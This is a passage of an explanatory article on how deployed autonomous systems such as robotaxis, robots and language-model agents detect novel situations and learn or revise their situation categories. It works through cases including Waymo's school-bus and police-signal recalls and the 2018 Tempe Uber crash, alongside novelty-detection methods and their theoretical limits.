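# How deployed autonomous systems learn and revise their categories of situations

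## What it means for a system to keep learning after deployment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, and software agents that handle customers' requests. Most rely on machine learning. Instead of writing out every rule, engineers fit a model to many examples, test it, and then deploy it, that is, put it into real use.

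A deployed autonomous system groups circumstances into *situation categories*. It treats the circumstances in a category alike because the same predictions and the same response fit them. For example, a car that recognises a stopped school bus predicts that children may cross, and waits. Training supplies the first set of categories, but after deployment the system still meets situations that fit none of them, or that resemble a known situation but call for a different response. Engineers can revise the categories between software releases, or the running system can revise them itself.

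### The closed-world assumption

Classical machine learning makes the *closed-world assumption* that everything a system encounters after deployment belongs to a category seen in training. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) write this as Y_test ⊆ Y_train, where Y_test is the set of class labels that can appear after deployment and Y_train is the set seen in training. In an open world, at least one class appears that was not in the training data.

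*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the argument, defines the closed-world assumption so that it excludes only new classes. Familiar classes may still change in appearance or become more common. Snow on a stop sign is consistent with the assumption, but a type of sign that appeared in no training image violates it.

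When the assumption fails, a model may give no sign of it. A standard classifier reports a probability for each class it knows, and these add up to one, so it has no way to report "none of these". It has to assign an unfamiliar object to a known class, and often does so with a high probability. *Open-world Machine Learning*, a review by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on existing lung data when COVID-19 appeared. Such a model cannot reliably identify the new disease, and unless it can report low confidence, doctors have no warning that the case lies outside its training. Zhu and colleagues add that a closed-world model does not group unfamiliar cases into new classes, and that training it on new data tends to make it worse at what it did well before.

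*Novelty detection*, also called out-of-distribution detection, means deciding that an input fits none of the known categories. It can make a system cautious, but handling the same case better next time requires the rest of the learning process.

### Policies, world models and two kinds of learning

The *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that turns what a system perceives into an action. The *world model* is the part that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the system's own actions. Either can be out of date while the other is sound. A robot arm that has practised on full boxes may correctly recognise an empty one as a box and still jerk it into the air, because its world model predicts the wrong weight. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (NYU Center for Data Science, 2026) describes such mismatches, including changed lighting and objects lighter than expected,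 and a method that lets a world model respond to them during planning, after training has ended. Some authors use "world model" more broadly; Liu and colleagues, for example, include a system's commonsense knowledge about objects and how they relate.

In *active learning*, the system chooses which cases to have labelled. Labelling usually takes a person's time, and a system that chooses cases well can often learn a category from far fewer labels. The person or other source that provides the labels is called the *oracle*, though its answers can be wrong.

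*Continual learning* is learning from a stream of new data while keeping earlier abilities. The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied a case at the engineering company Bosch, using five years of data on 25 product configurations. The models that predicted maintenance needs had to learn each new configuration and stay accurate on the older ones still in production. The machines generated too much sensor data for the company to keep all of it and retrain repeatedly. Continual-learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included training further on the new data and keeping a separate model for each configuration.

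That definition doesn't specify who runs the learning, or when. Engineers can apply a continual-learning method in an office to last month's data. Writers on language models often use "continual learning" more narrowly. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of forum essays, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. A company can therefore use continual learning in the older sense while none of its running systems learns by itself.

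### The learning cycle

Learning after deployment follows a cycle: detect a situation that fits the existing categories poorly, ask about it, create or revise a category, update the model, test the update, and release it. Research on open-world learning has concentrated on the early steps. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, describe a sequence in which a model rejects unknown inputs, groups them into new classes, and then extends its classifier to those classes. Companies accountable for the result focus more on testing and release.

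Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot knows a guest called John and greets him by name. When another man comes in, its vision system detects a misfit, because he matches no guest it has learned. The robot welcomes him to the hotel and asks his name, and he answers "David". It takes some pictures of him and labels them with his name, which gives it a new category and a small set of training examples. It then learns to recognise David without retraining on the earlier guests, and greets him by name the next time he appears.

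The exchange resembles active learning, since the robot decides to ask. But Liu and colleagues distinguish the two because active learning selects cases from an existing dataset, while the robot has to gather its own examples by interacting with people.

A robot in a real hotel needs more than novelty detection, which establishes only that no known category fits. The new arrival could be a dog or a courier. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step called characterization, in which the system describes the unfamiliar thing in terms of what it already knows and picks a response to match. The robot asks a person with luggage for a name, because that person is probably a guest, and does nothing about a person without luggage, whom it treats as irrelevant to its job. If the thing looks like an animal, the robot alerts an employee and learns to recognise it. The luggage test is crude, since the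 robot would ignore a guest returning from dinner, but it shows how much a system must already know before it can respond sensibly to something new.

Learning is also easier and safer in the hotel. The man being greeted can act as the oracle by giving his own name, and a wrong greeting leads to a bad review. On a road, the car has to respond safely before anyone can teach it anything. In Zhu and colleagues' version, a self-driving car meets a deer, or a hole in the road, that its training classes did not include. The low confidence score triggers an alarm, and the car slows down or stops. The system creates a class for the object and learns it only after that.

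The hotel greeting robot is hypothetical. The working example that Liu and colleagues present is a text interface that learns, during conversation, to match users' differently worded commands to the actions a program can perform. In the hotel story, nothing checks what the robot has learned about David before the robot relies on it. If a companion was standing in half of the pictures, no one would notice the error until the next greeting, if at all. Different kinds of deployed systems vary considerably in when this check happens and who is responsible for it.

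### Frozen systems, release learning and learning in operation

A *frozen system* does not change after deployment. A frozen greeting robot would welcome David as a stranger every morning. Under *release learning*, the robot would record the encounter, engineers would use such records to retrain or rewrite the software, and the hotel would later receive a tested version. In *learning in operation*, the running system changes its own weights, memory or rules without waiting for a release, as the robot in the original story does. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that store what it learned in training.

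Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of learning by who starts the update. In what they call open-world learning, a system can detect novel cases, but people label them and engineers start the retraining. In self-initiated learning, the system starts the process itself after deployment, without engineers.

A system under release learning does not change between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how this helps evaluation. Developers train a language model, fix its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, so people use the same model that the evaluators examined. The evaluation stays valid until the next version, which the evaluators test again.

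An agent built on a language model can keep an *experience store*, a memory outside the model's weights that holds records or lessons from past tasks. What the agent stores may change how it acts later, even though the weights stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as continual learning because, in its view, the model is only looking something up. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* does count it, and cites the instruction files where coding agents keep their insights as an early form. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether behaviour can change without a new release, and under it, an experience store that the running agent writes to is a form of learning in operation. The distinction between memory and weights still matters for repair, because an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody yet knows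 how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

### What cars, robots and language-model agents do in 2026

Cars use release learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company does this. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better behaviour for those events as training data. It tests the improvements in simulation and puts the new version on the road only after its safety process has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes much the same loop, but also includes cases from rider and community feedback and uses automatic labelling to sort cases.

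These are a company's descriptions of its own practice, but they match the regulatory position. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a reference site for vehicle regulations, regulated automotive safety systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before it is released as a controlled software update under UN Regulation No. 156.

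Training and deployment are mostly separate for robots too. The statement for the *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, says that even state-of-the-art robotic systems assume this split. The organisers want to end it, so they have some reason to stress it.

AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a method that lies between release learning and learning in operation. A fleet of robots shares a single policy, and some of the training takes place while the robots work. Records of their unaided work, and of the moments when people stepped in, go into a common store. Training on that store updates the policy, and the robots receive the new version. Wang et al. use this method because robots in service run into rare failures and human corrections that a fixed set of demonstrations cannot fully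 capture.

In agents built on language models, the weights change only when a new version is released, but the memory can change during operation. According to NeurIPS, today's frontier models are frozen at deployment, and any apparent adaptation comes from prompts, retrieved text, memory or external tools. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that what Anthropic's assistant Claude seems to remember about a user is kept in a separate database, which Claude consults when needed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a system that also pairs a frozen model with an external memory, but this memory turns each episode of the agent's work into written rules, using verdicts on the outcome and later corrections. The model can retrieve those rules when a similar request comes in.

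Releases can also be very frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model on users' responses and ships an improved version as often as every five hours. This is still release learning, because the company tests each new version before deploying it. The whole cycle, including the tests, takes about five hours, so there is little time for anyone to study a version before the next one replaces it.

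So far, language models have edited their own weights only in research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

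People disagree about how much systems should learn after deployment. Users and businesses want systems that stay current and don't repeat mistakes people have already corrected, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a safety evaluation becomes outdated as the model keeps learning. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects that scaling up today's systems will be enough to produce learning indistinguishable from that of humans.

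## What counts as a situation category

A situation category has four parts. For "school bus loading children", they are:

- a *membership test*, the evidence that places a case in the category: a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out;
- a *prediction* of what may happen next: children may step into the road, perhaps from behind the bus;
- a *response*: stop, and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back;
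- a *memory* of the evidence that put the system in this situation: the lights were flashing a moment ago, and nothing since has shown that they went off.

The parts need not be separate pieces of code. If a large neural network drives the car, perhaps no engineer ever wrote down "school bus loading children", and the category shows only in what the car does. The definition is still useful when something goes wrong, because one part can fail while the others work, and the repairs differ. Engineers need to improve the membership test if the car mistakes the bus for a lorry, or change the response if it recognises the loading bus but creeps past it.

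Memory is easy to overlook because tests on single photographs don't require it. On the road, a system has to recognize when a situation ends as well as when it begins, and it can get the ending wrong. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then moved off before its lights were off or its stop arm was in.

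### Objects, operating conditions and test scenarios

An object class is narrower than a situation category. A school bus is still a bus whether it is parked, moving with traffic or loading children, but the cars around it have to stop and wait only when it is loading children. A car could therefore label every bus correctly and still break the law on stopping for school buses. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the regulator explained that it had opened an investigation after a media report that one of the company's cars had failed to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus. The letter specifies that the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

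Police cars show the same gap. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the California Highway Patrol sometimes slows a freeway with a "traffic break", in which one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car caught behind one tried to drive past it. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. He only had to recognize that a police car moving this way was holding traffic back, which didn't require a new object class.

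The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system's developers allow it to work. It determines whether the system should be driving at all, while a situation category determines what the system should do about something it meets on the way. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one such domain. Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads that the company had mapped. The domain excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. The software would not engage outside the mapped area, but the human operator was responsible for enforcing the other limits.

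A domain like that contains many situations, and the system may not have a suitable category for each. A company can shrink the domain when a category fails. For example, Waymo stopped driving on US freeways in November 2026 while it worked on a remedy for cars that entered closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

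Engineers who test driverless cars use a further kind of grouping, the *scenario category*, to organise their tests and show which conditions they have covered. They sort tests under headings such as "pedestrian crosses between junctions at night", then vary the speeds, distances and lighting within each. The engineers already know that the figure in the road is a pedestrian, whereas the car has to work out what it is facing from its sensors. Their categories may also differ from the car's. For example, they may separate wet and dry roads where the car treats them alike, or put under one heading a series of moments that the car sorts into several categories.

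### When a distinction is worth making

Any category of situations can be divided further. Stopped vehicles differ in colour, size, purpose and number of passengers, but a self-driving car that kept a category for every combination would have too few examples of each to learn from. A distinction is worth making when it changes the best action.

Suppose that 1% of the stopped vehicles a car approaches from behind are school buses loading children. The penalty is 1 for waiting needlessly, 500 for passing a loading bus, and 0 for every other outcome. These figures are invented, but the penalties reflect how much worse it is to endanger a child than to be delayed.

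A car with the single category "stopped vehicle" has to choose one response for all of them. The average costs are:

- passing: 0.01 × 500 = 5
- waiting: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

With only one category, the car waits behind every stopped vehicle, including parked vans, because waiting has a lower average penalty than passing. With two categories and a reliable way to tell them apart, it waits behind buses that are loading and passes the rest, which reduces the average penalty per stopped vehicle from 0.99 to 0.

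That gain is entirely in time saved. The car with one coarse category never passes a loading bus, which is safe but makes the car nearly useless on a street full of deliveries. If the penalty for passing a loading bus were only 50, the car with one category would do better to pass everything, at an average penalty of 0.5, and adding the second category would prevent dangerous passes instead of delays.

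By the same arithmetic, if *p* is the probability that a stopped vehicle is a loading bus, waiting is better when 500*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/501 (about 0.2%). A further distinction helps with this decision only if it puts some vehicles above that threshold and others below it. Separating delivery vans from parked cars doesn't help, because both are below the threshold, nor does separating long school buses from short ones, because both are above it.

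In practice, membership tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the car never mistakes another vehicle for a loading bus but fails to recognize a fraction *m* of loading buses and passes them. Its average loss is then 0.01 × *m* × 500, or 5*m*. If it misses one in twenty, the loss is 0.25, still well below 0.99. If it misses more than 19.8%, the loss exceeds 0.99 and waiting behind every vehicle is better, because even those that look harmless are more than 0.2% likely to be loading buses. Loading buses still differ from other vehicles, but the car can no longer tell them apart accurately enough to change the best action.

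This standard depends on what the system can do. A car that can only wait or pass doesn't need to know whether a stopped van has someone at the wheel. If the car can also pull out slowly and leave extra room, knowing this becomes useful, because a driver may move off or open the door. The standard also assumes that someone knows how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. A system that is still learning has to estimate both, and it may need to record two kinds of case separately for a while to find out whether they call for different responses.

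### Recall 26E087: a signal the car could no longer see

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

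Waymo filed recall 26E087 over the fault on 19 November. It had begun sending out corrected software in mid-September and, as The Straits Times reported, finished on 6 November. The recall appears to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The car recognised the signal and responded correctly, but the response didn't last. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, reports Waymo's explanation that the driving system did not adequately maintain the officer's command while the officer was hidden. Waymo linked no other collision to the fault. Its explanation describes behaviour that more than one software defect could produce. The system might never have stored the signal, or it might have stored it and discarded it too early.

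In the terms of the definition, the failure was in the memory. The car had strong evidence that an officer was holding it back, and a blocked view gave it no reason to change that conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the officer still wants the car to stop ÷ chance of the observation if the officer doesn't)

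A lorry is equally likely to block the view whether the officer has stayed or left, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A clear view of the empty spot where the officer had been standing would change the odds, because it is much more likely if the officer has left.

A stop signal becomes less likely to still hold the longer the officer is out of view, since officers change their signals. If a stop signal lasts 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to end at any moment, the chance that it still holds after the officer has been hidden for 3 seconds is e^(−3/30), or about 90%. Saving a few seconds is far too small a benefit to justify a 90% chance of driving into the intersection against a stop signal.

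The clear intersection probably also misled the system. A gap in traffic is the cue to go at an ordinary stop sign, but when an officer is directing traffic, it may mean that the officer has just stopped one stream to release another. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Waymo on what appears to be the same crash, in Austin, Texas, although the public copy hides the day. The robotaxi stopped and "after cross traffic cleared, proceeded into the intersection". A passenger car then entered at an officer's direction. The robotaxi slowed to yield, but the two cars touched. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars needed towing.

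That report does not mention a stop signal to the robotaxi or a blocked view. Anyone working from it alone might classify the crash as a failure to yield and try to improve how the car reacts to crossing traffic. According to the later recall, the mistake came earlier, when the car started to move. The form also records that the car was within its operational design domain, so the domain's limits did not exclude it from being there.

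If the car remembered the signal for ever, it would block its lane indefinitely once the officer had walked away behind the lorry. A category therefore needs a test for leaving as well as one for entering, and the two can use different evidence. One clear hand signal is enough to enter "an officer is holding this lane". To leave it, the car should need positive evidence, such as a signal to go or a clear view that the officer has gone. If neither comes for a long time, it is safer for the car to edge forward for a better view or ask a person for help than to return to normal driving.

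Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, which is a question about the membership test. He also asks what happens if the police send a robotaxi down a route that leads to a highway where it isn't allowed to go. In that case, the right response to the situation conflicts with the operational design domain, and the car needs a rule for which prevails.

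### The Tempe crash: a person who fitted no class

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. The agency also named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor, and found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

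The system could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted where the object would go from the usual goal of that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's *tracking history*, the positions the system had already recorded for it. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the history and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
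|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

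The car's sensors detected her for more than five seconds as she walked across the road, but none of the predictions in the table has her crossing it. Whenever the label changed, the system lost the earlier positions that would have shown her direction. If a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

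At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The company had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. It then sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

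The car could have stopped in time if the system had predicted her path even as late as 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at once. According to the recorded speeds, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

In both Tempe and Austin, a system stopped using evidence that still applied. In Austin, the car lost sight of the officer. In Tempe, the sensors kept detecting the woman, but the system tied its memory of her to her label, so a change of label had much the same effect as losing sight of her. A system should attach its memory to the individual thing it is tracking, so that a new label can change the prediction without discarding earlier evidence, such as where the person was two seconds ago.

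The crash also shows what can happen to people who fit no class on the list. Someone pushing a bicycle is on foot, but their outline includes wheels and a frame. Adding a class for such people would still leave out someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley, and no list can cover every case. The cost standard suggests a more general repair. Once a figure is moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane, it matters little whether it is a cyclist or a pedestrian, because the best action in either case is to slow down. In Tempe, the system lost its record of the woman's movement when it reclassified her, although the change of class should not have affected its response.

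Much also depends on how a system handles the category "other". Uber's system gave unknown objects no goal, which is reasonable, since nobody can say where an unknown object is heading. But it then predicted that they would stay still, and it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uncertainty about where an object will go is a reason to allow for several paths, but the design allowed for only one. If the system had instead predicted that every unidentified object would dart in front of the car, the car would have braked for blowing rubbish. An object's recorded movement helps distinguish those likely to enter the car's path from those that are not, but the system discarded that record.

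Even the right label might not have saved her. Uber's system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from her speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. It had an object class for pedestrians but no situation category for a person crossing between crosswalks, although people do that every day.

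After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It then simulated the crash using the woman's known positions and a September 2018 version of the software. The new version labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, when she was about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself, and it had also changed how the system combined data from its sensors. Because of that change, and because the simulated car identified her correctly early on, the result doesn't establish whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough if her label had kept changing.

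## Noticing that a situation is new

Novelty detection usually has four steps. The system scores how badly an input fits what it has learned and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the system raises an alarm and carries out a fallback action. Creighton (2018), in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, describes this sequence after interviewing Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University.

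Dietterich recommends fallbacks that take energy out of the system, such as slowing a car, but stopping isn't always safe. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, the car has to allow for the ice and for whether the drivers behind can brake in time. An alarm in effect puts the input in an "unknown" category, and no single response suits everything in it.

### Four kinds of novelty score

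The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(logit of k) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all classes

If even the most probable class has a low probability, the input may be new. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that rejecting such inputs helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but still get a confident label. This test also loses information when the network's raw scores, called logits, are converted to probabilities. Logits of 12, 7 and 7 give the first class a probability of 98.7%, and so do logits of 5, 0 and 0, although the evidence for the class is much weaker in the second case. The highest logit preserves that difference, and Zhu and colleagues report that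 it works better than the highest probability.

A second kind of score measures how far an input is from the training data. Before its final step, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *features*. The system can measure the distance from these features to those of the nearest training example or to the average for each class. The *Mahalanobis distance* also accounts for how much a class varies in each direction, so a gap of 2 units counts for more where members of the class typically differ by 0.5 than where they differ by 4.

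A closely related method uses reconstruction error, which measures how poorly a network reproduces its input. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the example of NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also tried to reproduce the image. A poor copy suggested that the image was unfamiliar and the steering angle unreliable.

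A third approach is to compare several models trained on the same examples from different random starting weights. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but nothing makes them agree on other inputs, so disagreement suggests that an input is new. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) mentions a method that uses agreement in a similar way, to decide which group of learned classes an input belongs to. However, models with the same training data can also share a mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

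The fourth score is the world model's prediction error, the difference between the predicted outcome and the actual one. Unlike the other three, it depends on the outcome, so it is usually available only after the system has acted. A world model can also give earlier warning. In 2018 Dietterich's group planned to have an agent search ahead through predicted states and score them for novelty. If the search reached an unfamiliar state, the agent would take a safety action and request human help before getting there.

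### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a car passes through 100,000 scenes, of which 100 are new. Its detector catches 90% of the new scenes and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real, because new scenes are so rare. Ten new scenes raise no alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.09% of familiar scenes while still catching 90% of the new ones.

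If 8% of alarms are correct, whether to act on one depends on the fallback. Acting is worthwhile when ignoring a new scene would do more than about 11 times as much harm as an unnecessary fallback. Easing off the accelerator probably meets that standard, but stopping in traffic or calling a person each time may not. A system can therefore use a low threshold for a mild precaution and a higher one for a more disruptive response.

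Research benchmarks tend to hide this problem. Researchers typically test detectors on equal numbers of familiar and new inputs, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes. With 50,000 of each, the same detector would raise 45,000 real alarms and 500 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be real. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for using this unrealistic ratio.

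The usual measure of performance is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but an engineer still has to choose one threshold for the deployed system. *H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) lists the difficulty of that choice among the obstacles to deployment.

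### What theory can guarantee

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli, Dietterich and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to set a threshold that catches 95% of new things without labelled examples of them. With plenty of labelled examples, the threshold would be easy to set, but engineers could then simply train the classifier on those examples.

Their method uses two samples. The clean sample contains only known classes. The mixed sample has no labels and contains a share α of new things; recordings from cars in service would be one source. A detector trained on clean data gives every item a novelty score. For any score x, let F₀(x) be the share of clean items that score x or lower, and F_m(x) the same share for mixed items. The share of new things that score x or lower is then:

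F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α) × F₀(x)) ÷ α

For example, suppose that 10% of the mixed sample is new, and that 90% of clean items and 81.5% of mixed items score 0.6 or lower. Familiar items account for 0.9 × 90 = 81 of those 81.5 percentage points, and new items account for the other 0.5. Since new items make up 10 points of the mixed sample, 5% of them score 0.6 or lower. A threshold of 0.6 therefore catches 95% of new items but also flags 10% of familiar ones.

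Small errors matter in this calculation. If 82% of mixed items scored 0.6 or lower instead of 81.5%, the estimated share of missed novelties would double to 10%. This is why the guarantee needs large samples. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues proved that it holds if the number of items n in each sample satisfies:

n > ½ × ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1 ÷ ε)² × ((2 − α) ÷ α)²

Here δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is an allowance for sampling error. Suppose both are 5% and the engineers choose a threshold that should miss 5% of new items. They can then be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of new items. This takes about 315,000 items in each sample if 10% of the mixed sample is new, and about 3.5 billion if only 0.1% is new, as in the example of the 100,000 scenes.

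The method often worked with far fewer items than the formula requires. In Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues' experiments, which used samples of up to about 14,000 items, the detection rate came very close to the 95% target on the larger datasets. But the guarantee covers only missed novelties, so a poor detector can meet it by raising many false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% across six standard datasets and was higher on images.

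The method also needs an upper limit on α. An overestimate is safe, but overestimates of one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. A more serious limitation for road vehicles is that the method assumes future novelties will come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. That is reasonable for a survey of stream insects, the researchers' own example, but this year's recordings cannot include a vehicle model that goes on sale next year.

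In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a system trained only on known classes can learn to detect new ones. They call detection learnable if, as training data accumulate, some method's error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve, for every combination of known and new classes under consideration. They proved that no method can do this if those combinations are unrestricted.

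The main obstacle to detecting a new class is that it can overlap with known ones. At a distance, a mobility scooter and a child's ride-on car may produce the same few pixels. If a system knows only the scooter, the best label for those pixels depends on how common ride-on cars are, which the system can't learn from pictures of scooters. Even when classes don't overlap, detecting new ones can be impossible to learn. Roughly, if a model of limited capacity accepts an unlimited range of inputs as familiar, it has to generalise beyond its examples, and the range it accepts may include a new class.

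Fang and colleagues also proved that, with a suitable model, detection is learnable if new inputs always stay some minimum distance from familiar ones. The same holds if new and familiar inputs don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite but astronomically large, and learnability in this sense doesn't guarantee that a practical amount of training data will be enough. The researchers conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

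These results are compatible with the 2018 guarantee because the guarantee relies on unlabelled examples of the new things and a limit on how common they are, and Fang and colleagues exclude both. A company with a fleet on the road can collect such examples, which gives it an advantage over one that has only its original training set.

### Missing familiar features

Distance in feature space can fail badly as a measure of novelty. Dietterich reports an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A network learned 80 of the classes, and detectors then had to pick out images from the other 20. A detector that used the network's highest logit achieved an AUROC of 0.72. Two distance-based detectors scored 0.51 and 0.44, where guessing would score 0.5.

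A second experiment, with six known classes and four new ones, suggests why. Training had moved the known classes away from the centre of the feature space, while most of the new images stayed near the centre, so a method that looked for outliers missed them.

Dietterich explains this with the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that these networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network that was never trained on elephants would classify an elephant as new because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features the network has learned, and the trunk and tusks would play no part in the detection.

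To test this, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation fell, it was responding to something on the object. For new images, most of the highest logit came from features that responded to the object and counted in favour of a class. This is good evidence about how that score works, though other scores may behave differently.

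The hypothesis predicts trouble with new objects that look familiar, such as a lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade that sticks out far behind the trailer and swings across the next lane when the lorry turns. Suppose a car's network has learned ordinary lorries. In this example, with invented numbers, the cab adds 4 to the "lorry" logit, the wheels and trailer add 3 each, and the alarm sounds when the highest logit is below 6.

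| What the car sees | Highest logit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary lorry | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | no |
| A lorry with a turbine blade | 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10 | no |
| An ordinary lorry, mostly behind a hedge | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | yes |

A novelty detector can flag an ordinary lorry as new and fail to flag a dangerous one. Dietterich gives an example of each error. An obstruction that hides an object's familiar features causes a false alarm, while a classifier would accept an elephant with wings as an elephant.

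Dietterich concludes that detecting this kind of novelty requires distances, or a model of which features normally occur together. Either works only if the network has features that represent the blade. A network trained to separate a fixed set of classes learns only the features that distinguish those classes. He therefore sees promise in networks trained on much broader data, which are more likely to have features for objects outside the task.

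### Detection while the known classes grow

A deployed system learns some of the new situations it meets, so what counts as new keeps changing. Its detector has to stop flagging the situations it has learned while still flagging other new ones.

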